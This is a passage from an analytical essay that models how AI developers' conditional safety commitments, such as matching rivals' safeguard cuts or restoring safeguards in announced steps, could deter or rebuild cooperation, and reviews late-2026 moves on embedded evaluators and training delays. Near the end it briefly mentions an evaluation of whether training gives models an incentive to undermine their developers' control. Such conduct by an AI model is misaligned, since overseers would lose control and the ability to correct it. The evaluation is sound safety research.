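
and no partial matching reaches that rate. Even with exact matching, the defector would lose only 0.54 for each 1 it saved. With two rivals instead of five, the required rate is 0.74, and with three it is already 1.11.

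Under a k-of-n rule, the first k − 1 defections trigger no response. If k is 2, one developer can drop its safeguards for good and earn 3 a round while the rest earn 1.4. Every developer would like to be that one, so several might drop their safeguards at once, each hoping to be first. The kth defector does face a response, but from fewer companies, since those that have already dropped their safeguards have none left to relax.

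| What sets off the response | Chance of a false trigger per round | Defections that cost nothing | Lowest matching rate that deters the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one rival | 26% | 0 | 0.37 |
| Two rivals | 3.3% | 1 | 0.46 |
| Three rivals | 0.2% | 2 | 0.62 |
| The average rival | 26%, but with a fifth of the response | None of them pays its full cost | 1.85 |

A clause that matches half of a rival's shortfall can therefore wait for two lapses but not for three. Waiting for two also protects less against error than the table suggests. Once one developer has really cut its safeguards, a single false finding about any of the other five sets off a response, and the chance of that is 23% per round. The defector suffers from those responses too, but at m = 0.5 they offset only about a quarter of what it saves.

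A drafter can close most of this gap by also counting repeated lapses:

"We will relax a safeguard only if outside evaluators have confirmed lapses by two rivals in the same release cycle, or two lapses by one rival within four release cycles."

With six developers, this raises the chance of a false trigger from 3.3% to about 6.6%, still only a quarter of the rate when any one lapse is enough. A rival that drops its safeguards for good faces a response one round later than under the any-one rule. Half-matching still deters it, because deterrence requires a matching rate of only 0.41. A rival that cuts its safeguards only once every four rounds escapes a response, as it does with two developers.

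Weighted averages have the same weakness as plain ones. A rival loses 3m times its weight, so at m = 0.5 a clause would deter only a rival with at least 74% of the total weight. Market share is also a poor guide to danger, since a company with few customers can release a very capable open-weight model. Weighting by capability is better, but the developer would probably choose how to measure it.

### Does the gain really split among rivals?

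The figure of 1.85 depends on assuming that five rivals' safeguards are together worth no more to a developer than one rival's were. This is plausible for the commercial part of b, because a company with five competitors loses less when one of them speeds up than it would if that one were its only competitor.

Danger doesn't divide in this way, because a disaster at any one company could harm all the others, however many there are. If each rival's full safeguards were worth 3 to a developer, the defector would lose 3m under the average rule, and a rate of 0.37 would again be enough. If half of that value came from reduced danger and half from commercial effects, the required rate would be 0.62.

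So the average rule works best when relaxing safeguards adds real danger, but OpenAI's condition on overall risk is meant to prevent that kind of relaxation. A clause with such a condition has to rely mostly on the commercial effect, which shrinks as the number of rivals grows.

Experiments on group size partly support the distinction. Barcelo and Capraro (2015), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, found that larger groups cooperated more in a public-goods game but less in a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players, and concluded that there is no general answer to whether larger groups cooperate more. *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes* compared groups of 4, 20 and 40. When the total return on a contribution stayed fixed, so that each member's share was smaller in larger groups, groups of 20 cooperated less, although groups of 40 did not. Both studies used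 one-shot games, so nobody could change a contribution in response to others in a later round, although the second study also tested punishment and a choice of partners by reputation. The group-size results show how people weigh a diluted benefit, but they are weak evidence about deterrence in a repeated game.

### What theory says about reciprocity in groups

Theorists have long doubted that reciprocity works in large groups. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, note that existing models suggested cooperation among non-relatives was evolutionarily stable only in small groups. Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, give the usual reasons, which are that reputations become harder to track and each player has less influence on the rest. Much of this work, including a 1988 paper by Robert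 Boyd and Peter Richerson, studies players who follow a k-of-n rule, cooperating as long as enough others did so in the previous round. If the rule requires everyone to cooperate, one error ends cooperation, and if it requires fewer, some players can defect without retaliation.

Bendor and Mookherjee (1987), in *Institutional Structure and the Logic of Ongoing Collective Action*, found that reciprocity can sustain cooperation in a repeated n-player Prisoner's Dilemma if everyone can perfectly monitor how individual choices affect the group's payoffs. Once monitoring is uncertain, reciprocity quickly becomes less valuable, and rewards and penalties from a central authority become relatively more useful. Bendor and Mookherjee favour combining reciprocity within small subgroups with incentives administered by a central body. This arrangement was more stable than reciprocity alone and often produced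 more cooperation than central control alone.

A later comment, *The Long-Run Advantages of Centralization for Collective Action*, corrects a mathematical error in their article and finds a stronger case for central monitoring and enforcement, because a headquarters can detect and replace less able members and so improve the group over time. This argument applies to AI developers only if a regulator can stop a careless company from training or releasing models.

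No such authority over AI developers exists yet. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants common standards, applied consistently, so that companies taking more precautions aren't at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI leaves open how anyone would enforce these standards and what role governments would play.

Suppose developers are split into two groups of three, and each responds only to the other two in its group, its closest competitors. At m = 0.5, a 20-point slip then leads to shortfalls of 70 points instead of 130, and the other group isn't affected. If the two closest competitors account for 80% of the harm a developer suffers when rivals relax, a matching rate of 0.46 is still enough to deter it from slipping. If they account for only their equal share, 40%, the rate has to be 0.93.

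Hilbe and colleagues are more optimistic about what a single player can do. They study zero-determinant strategies, which let a player fix a linear relationship between its own average payoff and that of the others, whatever the others do. In one of them, proportional tit-for-tat, a player cooperates with a probability equal to the share of others who cooperated in the last round. This guarantees that the player earns as much as the others do on average, in a group of any size. These results are for games that go on indefinitely, and hold approximately for long finite ones.

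Proportional tit-for-tat amounts to exactly matching the average rival. It guarantees that a developer will not fall behind its rivals as a group, but a lone defector can still do better than everyone else. In the six-developer model, a lone defector would still gain by defecting.

A group of players has more influence than a single player. With the payoffs used here, the formulas in Hilbe and colleagues' paper imply that no single developer out of six can fix the average payoff of the other five. Two developers that coordinate can hold the other four to an average of exactly 1 a round, and three can set the others' average anywhere between 0.33 and 1.67. Pan, Hao and colleagues (2015) likewise find in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* that one player can fix the others' total payoff only if there are few players or the multiplier on contributions is small. Fixing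 the others' payoff would not deter them, because they would earn the same whatever they did, but it indicates how much leverage a group has.

Hilbe and colleagues ran simulations with seven players and randomly chosen opponents. In these simulations, sufficiently large alliances did best for themselves when they were generous, because strict alliances hurt their own members when they retaliated against outsiders. Developers that formed such an alliance would have to consider competition law.

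### Aiming the response at one developer

Relaxing safeguards in response to one rival also hurts everyone else. If one developer drops its safeguards and the other five relax theirs by half, the defector's payoff falls from 3 to 1.5 a round, and the payoff of each of the other five falls from 1.4 to 0.7. Together the five lose 3.5 a round to reduce the defector's payoff by 1.5, so they have good reason to call off the response.

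Measures such as publicity, a report to a regulator or the withdrawal of commercial favours avoid this. At δ = 0.9, deterring a complete cut requires a loss of 1.11 in the next round, or about 0.22 from each of five companies. If only three take part, each must impose 0.37, and every company might prefer to leave this to the others. Publishing evidence is easier to arrange because one company can do it for all. However, a persistent defector has to lose 1.11 in every round, and the effect of bad publicity may well fade.

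*Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) considers expulsion from the group, another response aimed only at the defector. It starts from a game with a known number of rounds, where the only equilibrium without expulsion is defection in every round. Nobody can expel a careless company from the AI industry, but other developers could exclude it from joint purchasing, early access to one another's models or a common certification scheme.

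A clause could therefore use only targeted measures against one or two defectors, and relax general safeguards only when three have defected. A careful developer would then lose 1.11 to a false finding in one round out of twenty, or about 0.06 a round on average, but the finding would not lower anyone's safeguards. False findings would lead to a general relaxation in only 0.2% of rounds.

The design depends on how strong the targeted measures are. If they cost a defector only 0.5 a round, the first two defectors each still gain 0.55 for every 1 they save. A matching rate of 0.34 would deter a third, since it would face both the targeted measures and matching. Two companies could then be careless while four stay careful. That is worse than full deterrence, but the public would probably prefer it to an any-one rule that lowers safeguards by mistake in a quarter of all rounds.

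### Which rivals to count

Counting fewer companies is the simplest way to reduce false triggers. With three developers instead of six, the chance of at least one false finding falls from 26% to 14%. Both companies already limit the count with capability thresholds.

A fixed threshold limits the number of rivals counted only for a while, because more developers will cross it as the technology spreads. With 15 developers, the chance of at least one false finding is 54% in each round. A clause could instead count only rivals whose models are at least as capable as the developer's own in the relevant area. This would lose little deterrence, because a company far behind the frontier probably suffers less commercially when a leader relaxes its safeguards. A trailing company could still release something dangerous, and a developer could respond with targeted measures or stronger defences.

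Anthropic's duty to match careful competitors has the opposite problem, because it applies only if the evidence is strong for every one of them. If all five rivals were careful and Anthropic had an 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, the duty would apply 33% of the time. If the duty required strong evidence for all but one, it would apply 74% of the time, but Anthropic might then have to delay while a careless competitor went ahead.

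A harder choice is whether to count a rival that never promised any safeguards. It has broken no commitment and may continue without safeguards whatever others do. If the others match the least careful rival at m = 0.5, all five stay 50 points short of full safeguards permanently, and each earns 0.7 a round. If they exclude it, they keep full safeguards and each earns 1.4.

Excluding companies weakens deterrence among those that remain, because fewer can respond. With one company excluded, the lowest matching rate that deters another company is 0.46. It rises to 0.62 with two excluded and to 0.93 with three. With four excluded, the last two would each earn −0.4 by keeping their safeguards, and would do better with no safeguards.

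Excluding developers that have never published safety commitments also rewards a company for promising nothing. An excluded developer earns 3 a round and faces no response, so others have a reason to stay out or to withdraw their policies. California's SB 53 limits this only slightly, since a company can promise very little in the framework the law requires. A drafter can prevent the most obvious abuse by treating withdrawal as a lapse: "We do not count a developer that has never published safety commitments. A developer that has published them remains covered, and if it withdraws or weakens them without an equivalent replacement, we will treat that as a lapse." Targeted measures or the law would still have to deal with companies that never made a promise.

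## Raising safeguards again after a round of relaxation

Suppose a careless rival triggers several developers' clauses, and they all relax their safeguards as far as the clauses allow. The rival then repairs its safeguards or goes out of business. A clause such as OpenAI's section 4.3 sets conditions for lowering safeguards but doesn't require anyone to raise them again. By then, each developer can also point to the others' weak safeguards as a reason not to raise its own.

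### Why permission to relax has no way back

In the two-developer model (b = 3, c = 1), returning to full safeguards together would be worth 20 to each developer at δ = 0.9. But a developer that restores its safeguards alone earns −1 a round instead of 0, so if its rival keeps safeguards at their lowest level, its best reply is to do the same.

A developer that has dropped all its safeguards can no longer punish a rival by relaxing them. It can only offer a reward, by raising its safeguards if the rival does. An expiry date on the relaxation forces A to restore its safeguards for at least one round, but A may relax them again if B hasn't restored its own.

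A drafter can avoid much of the problem by writing the rule as a ceiling: "Our shortfall will never exceed half of the rival's latest confirmed shortfall." If A and B both adopt this rule and start with no safeguards, each must reach 50 points in the next round, then 75, then 87.5. After seven rounds they are within 1 point of full safeguards. They can't settle below full safeguards, because two shortfalls can't each be at most half of the other unless both are zero. A ceiling equal to the rival's whole shortfall wouldn't work, because two developers with no safeguards could comply forever without adding any.

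The ceiling restores both developers' safeguards only if both have it. If B has no clause and keeps its safeguards at the lowest level, A can remain 50 points short indefinitely. A then needs a way to persuade B to raise them.

### Matching a rival's improvements

One way to raise safeguards again is for A to promise to match B's improvements. Suppose A raises its safeguards by u points for every point that B raises and keeps. In every round, each point costs B an amount proportional to c and earns it an amount proportional to δbu. B therefore gains by raising its safeguards if u is at least c/(δb), or 0.37, which is also the minimum for deterrence. If A matches exactly, a 20-point improvement costs B 0.2 in the first round and earns it a net 0.4 in every later round.

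A takes no risk by promising to match B, because it benefits from B's stronger safeguards before it has to strengthen its own. But B would also rather wait, so if both developers promise only to match each other, their safeguards will stay where they are.

Anthropic's promise to try to copy a competitor's better protections at similar cost ("general upleveling") could raise safeguards again after a relaxation. GovAI considers the promise a valuable addition and encourages other companies to adopt it. Even an expensive protection can qualify, because the condition compares Anthropic's cost with the competitor's. The promise is weaker for protections that take time, because Anthropic doesn't commit to delaying anything for them.

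One careful rival is enough to trigger this promise, whereas one careless rival is enough to trigger OpenAI's clause. Random errors in assessing five rivals will nearly always make at least one look better than it is and another look worse. A developer that matches the most careful rival it can find will therefore tend to overshoot, which costs it money but benefits the public.

One developer still has to improve its safeguards first. GovAI suggests some inexpensive commitments that Anthropic could have made without waiting for anyone, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or a rule that the board must approve the deployment of models above a certain capability. Rivals could check and copy most of these more easily than a security programme.

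### Starting high or starting low

According to GovAI, Anthropic's policy used to set a high baseline for safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if rivals were careless. The new policy sets a lower baseline, which Anthropic could raise if rivals were careful or if it had a clear lead. Anthropic kept the protections it already had, so the lower baseline applies to future safeguards, such as security against theft by states.

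Both policies end with strong safeguards if every rival is careful and weak ones if every rival is careless. They differ when every developer is waiting to see what the others do, because safeguards then stay at the level where they started, whether high or low.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, argues that companies don't yet know enough to choose binding commitments wisely and will regret some of them. He says he expected such commitments to work mainly by building support for regulation, but that political support for slowing AI has fallen well short of what he hoped. On this view, a high starting point that no other company follows does little to reduce the industry's risk and may leave the careful company behind.

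Zvi Mowshowitz grants part of this in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on his blog thezvi. He would rather Anthropic openly weaken its policy than quietly break it, and he relays the argument that Anthropic went first so that others would follow, that nobody did, and that it should admit this. But he credits the old policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, which lawmakers in California and New York then drew on. Going first therefore seems to have persuaded rivals to publish policies, but not to promise to pause.

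Mowshowitz mainly objects that the new position goes well beyond the old footnote about rivals. In his reading, Anthropic is now willing to cross a threshold first unless others commit to holding back, and he expects this to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety. Oliver Habryka, whom he quotes, thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still be held accountable for breaking its promise. Other critics argue that a company need not treat political support as fixed, because a leading developer could help create it by saying publicly that a pause is possible and desirable.

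Trust matters for more than Anthropic's reputation, because each developer that restores its safeguards needs the others to believe it will keep them in place. Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period in a way that significantly hurt its own interests.

Economic theory gives some support to starting low. In two papers on "starting small" (1999 and 2002), Joel Watson modelled two partners, each unsure whether the other will cheat, who raise the stakes over time. If they start with little enough at stake, trustworthy partners can build up to full cooperation, however suspicious they are at first.

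How fast the developers raise their safeguards also matters. Suppose B might be a developer with a δ of only 0.2, which is too impatient ever to keep full safeguards. It will eventually cut them, and it will do so when it gains most. It waits another round only if the next level is more than 1.67 times the current one. If both developers start at 20 points and raise their safeguards by half each round (20, 30, 45, 68, 100), B gains most by cutting at once, when A loses only 0.2. If they double their safeguards each round, B waits until both reach 80 points before cutting.

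But a slow climb is expensive when B is trustworthy. Starting at 20 points instead of 100 costs each developer about 4.2 in today's terms, and it saves A only 0.8 if B cheats. Considering only money, A should start low only if it thinks B is at least 84% likely to cheat. If a complete cut would also give B a lead that costs A 7, the threshold falls to about 40%. The public also goes without strong safeguards during the climb.

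These numbers support starting high for safeguards that developers already have, and starting low only where developers deeply distrust each other or could lose a lasting lead. Version 3 partly follows this approach, since it keeps the ASL-3 protections whatever rivals do. But Watson's partners expect the stakes to grow, and version 3 has no agreed schedule for raising safeguards across companies. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets dates for some of the company's own goals, but Anthropic says these are not hard commitments.

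### Small steps announced in advance

The psychologist Charles Osgood designed a method for rivals who are stuck and distrust each other. He set it out in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), with the United States and the Soviet Union in mind, and called it graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side takes a series of small conciliatory steps without waiting for an agreement. His main rules carry over to AI developers fairly well:

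- Announce the series beforehand and explain its purpose. A rival that sees a developer strengthen one filter may take it for routine maintenance. If the developer has published a schedule, the rival knows that more will follow.
- Carry out each step on the announced date, whether or not the rival has promised anything. Otherwise the announcement is only an offer to negotiate, which for AI companies also raises antitrust questions.
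- Invite the rival to reply, and accept a reply in a different form. A rival might restore its monitoring in answer to a developer that has restored its access limits.
- Make each step clear and easy to verify. Safeguards on released models meet this test better than internal ones, unless an outside evaluator can inspect the internal ones.
- Continue for a while even if no reply comes, because the rival may need time to decide that the steps are sincere.
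- Let the size of later steps depend on the reply.
- Answer exploitation in proportion. If the rival uses the opportunity to cut further, the developer takes back about as much as the rival took, and then returns to the schedule.
- Keep a secure minimum. Osgood wanted each country to hold on to its nuclear deterrent and its ability to resist a conventional attack throughout.

The last rule needs the most adaptation. Osgood's minimum protected the country that took the risk, whereas the fixed minimum discussed earlier protects the public from a developer that relaxes its safeguards. A developer that raises its safeguards risks falling behind its rivals, so its equivalent of a nuclear deterrent is whatever position it needs to remain a serious competitor. It could decide in advance how many weeks of its lead it is willing to give up before a rival responds.

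Suppose A raises its safeguards by 10 points, keeps them there for three rounds, and then withdraws the increase if B hasn't matched it. If B never matches it, A loses 0.27 in present value. If B matches it in round 2 and both maintain it, A gains 1.7. The attempt is worthwhile if A thinks there is at least a 14% chance that B will match the increase, whatever its size. If A gains only 1.5 from B's full safeguards instead of 3, the chance must be at least 44%. If the gain is 3 but each round has about an even chance of being the last (δ of about 0.48), the chance must be at least 67%, so GRIT is a poor choice for developers that expect the race to end soon.

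B gains by answering if δb ≥ c, the same condition under which a full response deters a cut. But because A has promised to hold the step for three rounds, B does best to wait until the third. Osgood's rule about later steps reduces this problem, because B loses something by waiting if A's next step will be larger the sooner B replies.

A developer could publish something like this:

"We will restore our monitoring in four equal steps, one every three months from 1 March. We will take the first two steps whatever other developers do, and an outside evaluator will confirm each one. We invite other developers to strengthen a safeguard of their choice. If one does so before the second step, we will complete the remaining steps together. If one cuts its safeguards instead, we will reverse no more than our latest step."

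### Evidence from the laboratory and the Cold War

Svenn Lindskold, a social psychologist, tested parts of GRIT in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly by having people play games like the Prisoner's Dilemma against a simulated partner. Participants tended to cooperate more when the partner announced conciliatory moves and then carried them out than when it played tit-for-tat. These results support the rules on announcing steps and keeping to them. But the stakes were small, and the experimenters designed the simulated partner to keep its word, while real rivals can lie. When Arechar and colleagues let players send false messages, the messages raised cooperation only when the gains from cooperating were large enough.

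The best-known historical case is President Kennedy's policy in 1963, which the sociologist Amitai Etzioni analysed in "The Kennedy Experiment" (1967). In a speech on 10 June, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, and the government stopped jamming Western broadcasts. Within days, Nikita Khrushchev announced that he would halt production of strategic bombers. The two governments agreed on a hotline that month, and in August they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

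The sequence looks much like Osgood's plan, but other causes could have produced it. Both governments had come close to nuclear war over Cuba eight months earlier. They had been negotiating about nuclear tests for years, and the Soviet Union was falling out with China. Several of the steps gave up little military advantage, so they may have improved the mood more than they reduced the danger. It is impossible to know how much of this would have happened without the speech.

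*Three-Way Street* (1990), by Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman, uses records of events between the United States, the Soviet Union and China over four decades rather than a single episode. It found that the powers did reciprocate, and its analysis favoured sustained initiatives over single gestures, since governments change course slowly. The study scores very different acts, from trade deals to threats, on a single scale of cooperation, and it infers reciprocity mostly from timing. If a crisis or a change of leader softens both governments and one reacts faster, the slower one will seem to be reciprocating.

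Unlike these governments, AI companies can change a policy in weeks, which could help them raise safeguards again. But the public can see much less of what companies do, and if a company responds late, its competitors may already have moved ahead.

### The steps of late 2026

Between September and December 2026, the leading AI companies took several steps that resemble GRIT. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like that of its own employees, without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with more than 100 signatories. It also links to posts on the subject by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, and welcomes the companies' calls for embedded evaluators.

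Anthropic carried out its promise about a month later. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. By GRIT's standards this was a good step, because Anthropic announced it in advance and took it before any rival did, and because outsiders can check it. But it was incomplete. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, only METR has the highest of three planned levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need Anthropic's approval to publish.

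OpenAI replied on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026), which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". The team will examine, among other things, whether training gives models an incentive to undermine their developers' control. OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work.

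It is doubtful that OpenAI's programme matches Anthropic's step. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, which it expects to deepen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is pleased with the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

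In September, OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work. By 3 December, Mowshowitz had described OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model in *AI #197*, so the pause did not keep the company from the frontier for long.

Anthropic took further steps on 30 November, when it said it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. The wait is about 8% of a six-month release cycle, and Amodei presents it as a small first step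 towards a speed limit.

These steps follow GRIT less closely. Anthropic announced the delay when the original start date had passed or was about to. According to Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors on 26 October. Tech Trenches also argues that outsiders can't verify the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and will decide when its safety work is good enough. The waiting period has a similar gap, because it exempts safety research and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

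It is also hard to tell how much the delay cost. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company's shares closed 15.9% higher that day. One would not expect that if investors thought the delay very damaging, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day. Six weeks is probably shorter than the extended pause that would make Mowshowitz take back his criticism, although he might count it as a start.

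The other large developers did less:

| Developer | What it agreed to or did | Embedded evaluators with employee-like access | Delay or pause in answer to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Four outside assessors with narrower access; paused in September | Pledged, so far delivered in part | None announced; the September pause came before Anthropic disclosed its delay |
| Google | Signed the White House accord; planning a standards body with OpenAI and Anthropic | None announced | None announced; released four new Gemini models in recent months |
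| Meta | Signed the White House accord | None announced | None announced |
| xAI (SpaceXAI) | Signed the White House accord | None announced | None announced |

The accord's signatories promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). On 3 December they agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Google, Meta and xAI have therefore accepted a weaker form of Anthropic's first step, at least on paper. Google has shown no sign of slowing down. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google DeepMind, said that "being at the frontier is priority zero" (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better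 AI*).

During these months Anthropic moved first, OpenAI followed, and the other signatories promised something similar. For several reasons, this order of events can't show that going first worked.

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and the incidents that came to light afterwards put pressure on every developer to invite outside scrutiny. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California also sued OpenAI in the week the company named its assessors. OpenAI's announcement tied the programme to the accord and, as Mowshowitz points out, didn't mention Altman's pledge.

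Some of the cooperation also began before Anthropic moved. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, relays a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body before Amodei's September essay. A July essay by Google DeepMind's Hassabis had prompted the talks, so Google DeepMind arguably went first. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

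The sequence is only weak evidence that Anthropic's example influenced OpenAI. Suppose the breach, the accord and the lawsuit alone gave OpenAI a 70% chance of bringing in outside assessors by the end of the year, and Anthropic's influence would have raised that to 90%. Someone who initially thought it 50% likely that the example mattered should raise that estimate only to 56% on learning that OpenAI brought them in.

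The form of OpenAI's reply is more informative about Anthropic's influence than its timing. The accord required an outside auditor or evaluator, while Anthropic had promised employee-like access. If OpenAI had granted that level of access, it would have gone beyond the accord as Anthropic's promise did, which would have been fairly good evidence of influence. Instead, it delivered something closer to what the accord required. The strongest evidence that Anthropic's example mattered is Altman's pledge, which he made explicitly in response to Anthropic's and which OpenAI has only partly kept.

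The 14-day wait may be a cleaner test of Anthropic's influence, because neither the breach nor the accord called for that particular rule. If Google or OpenAI adopts a similar wait within the next few release cycles, Anthropic's example will be a likely cause. The test would not work if Congress first adopted Amodei's proposals, which, according to Tech Trenches, would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.
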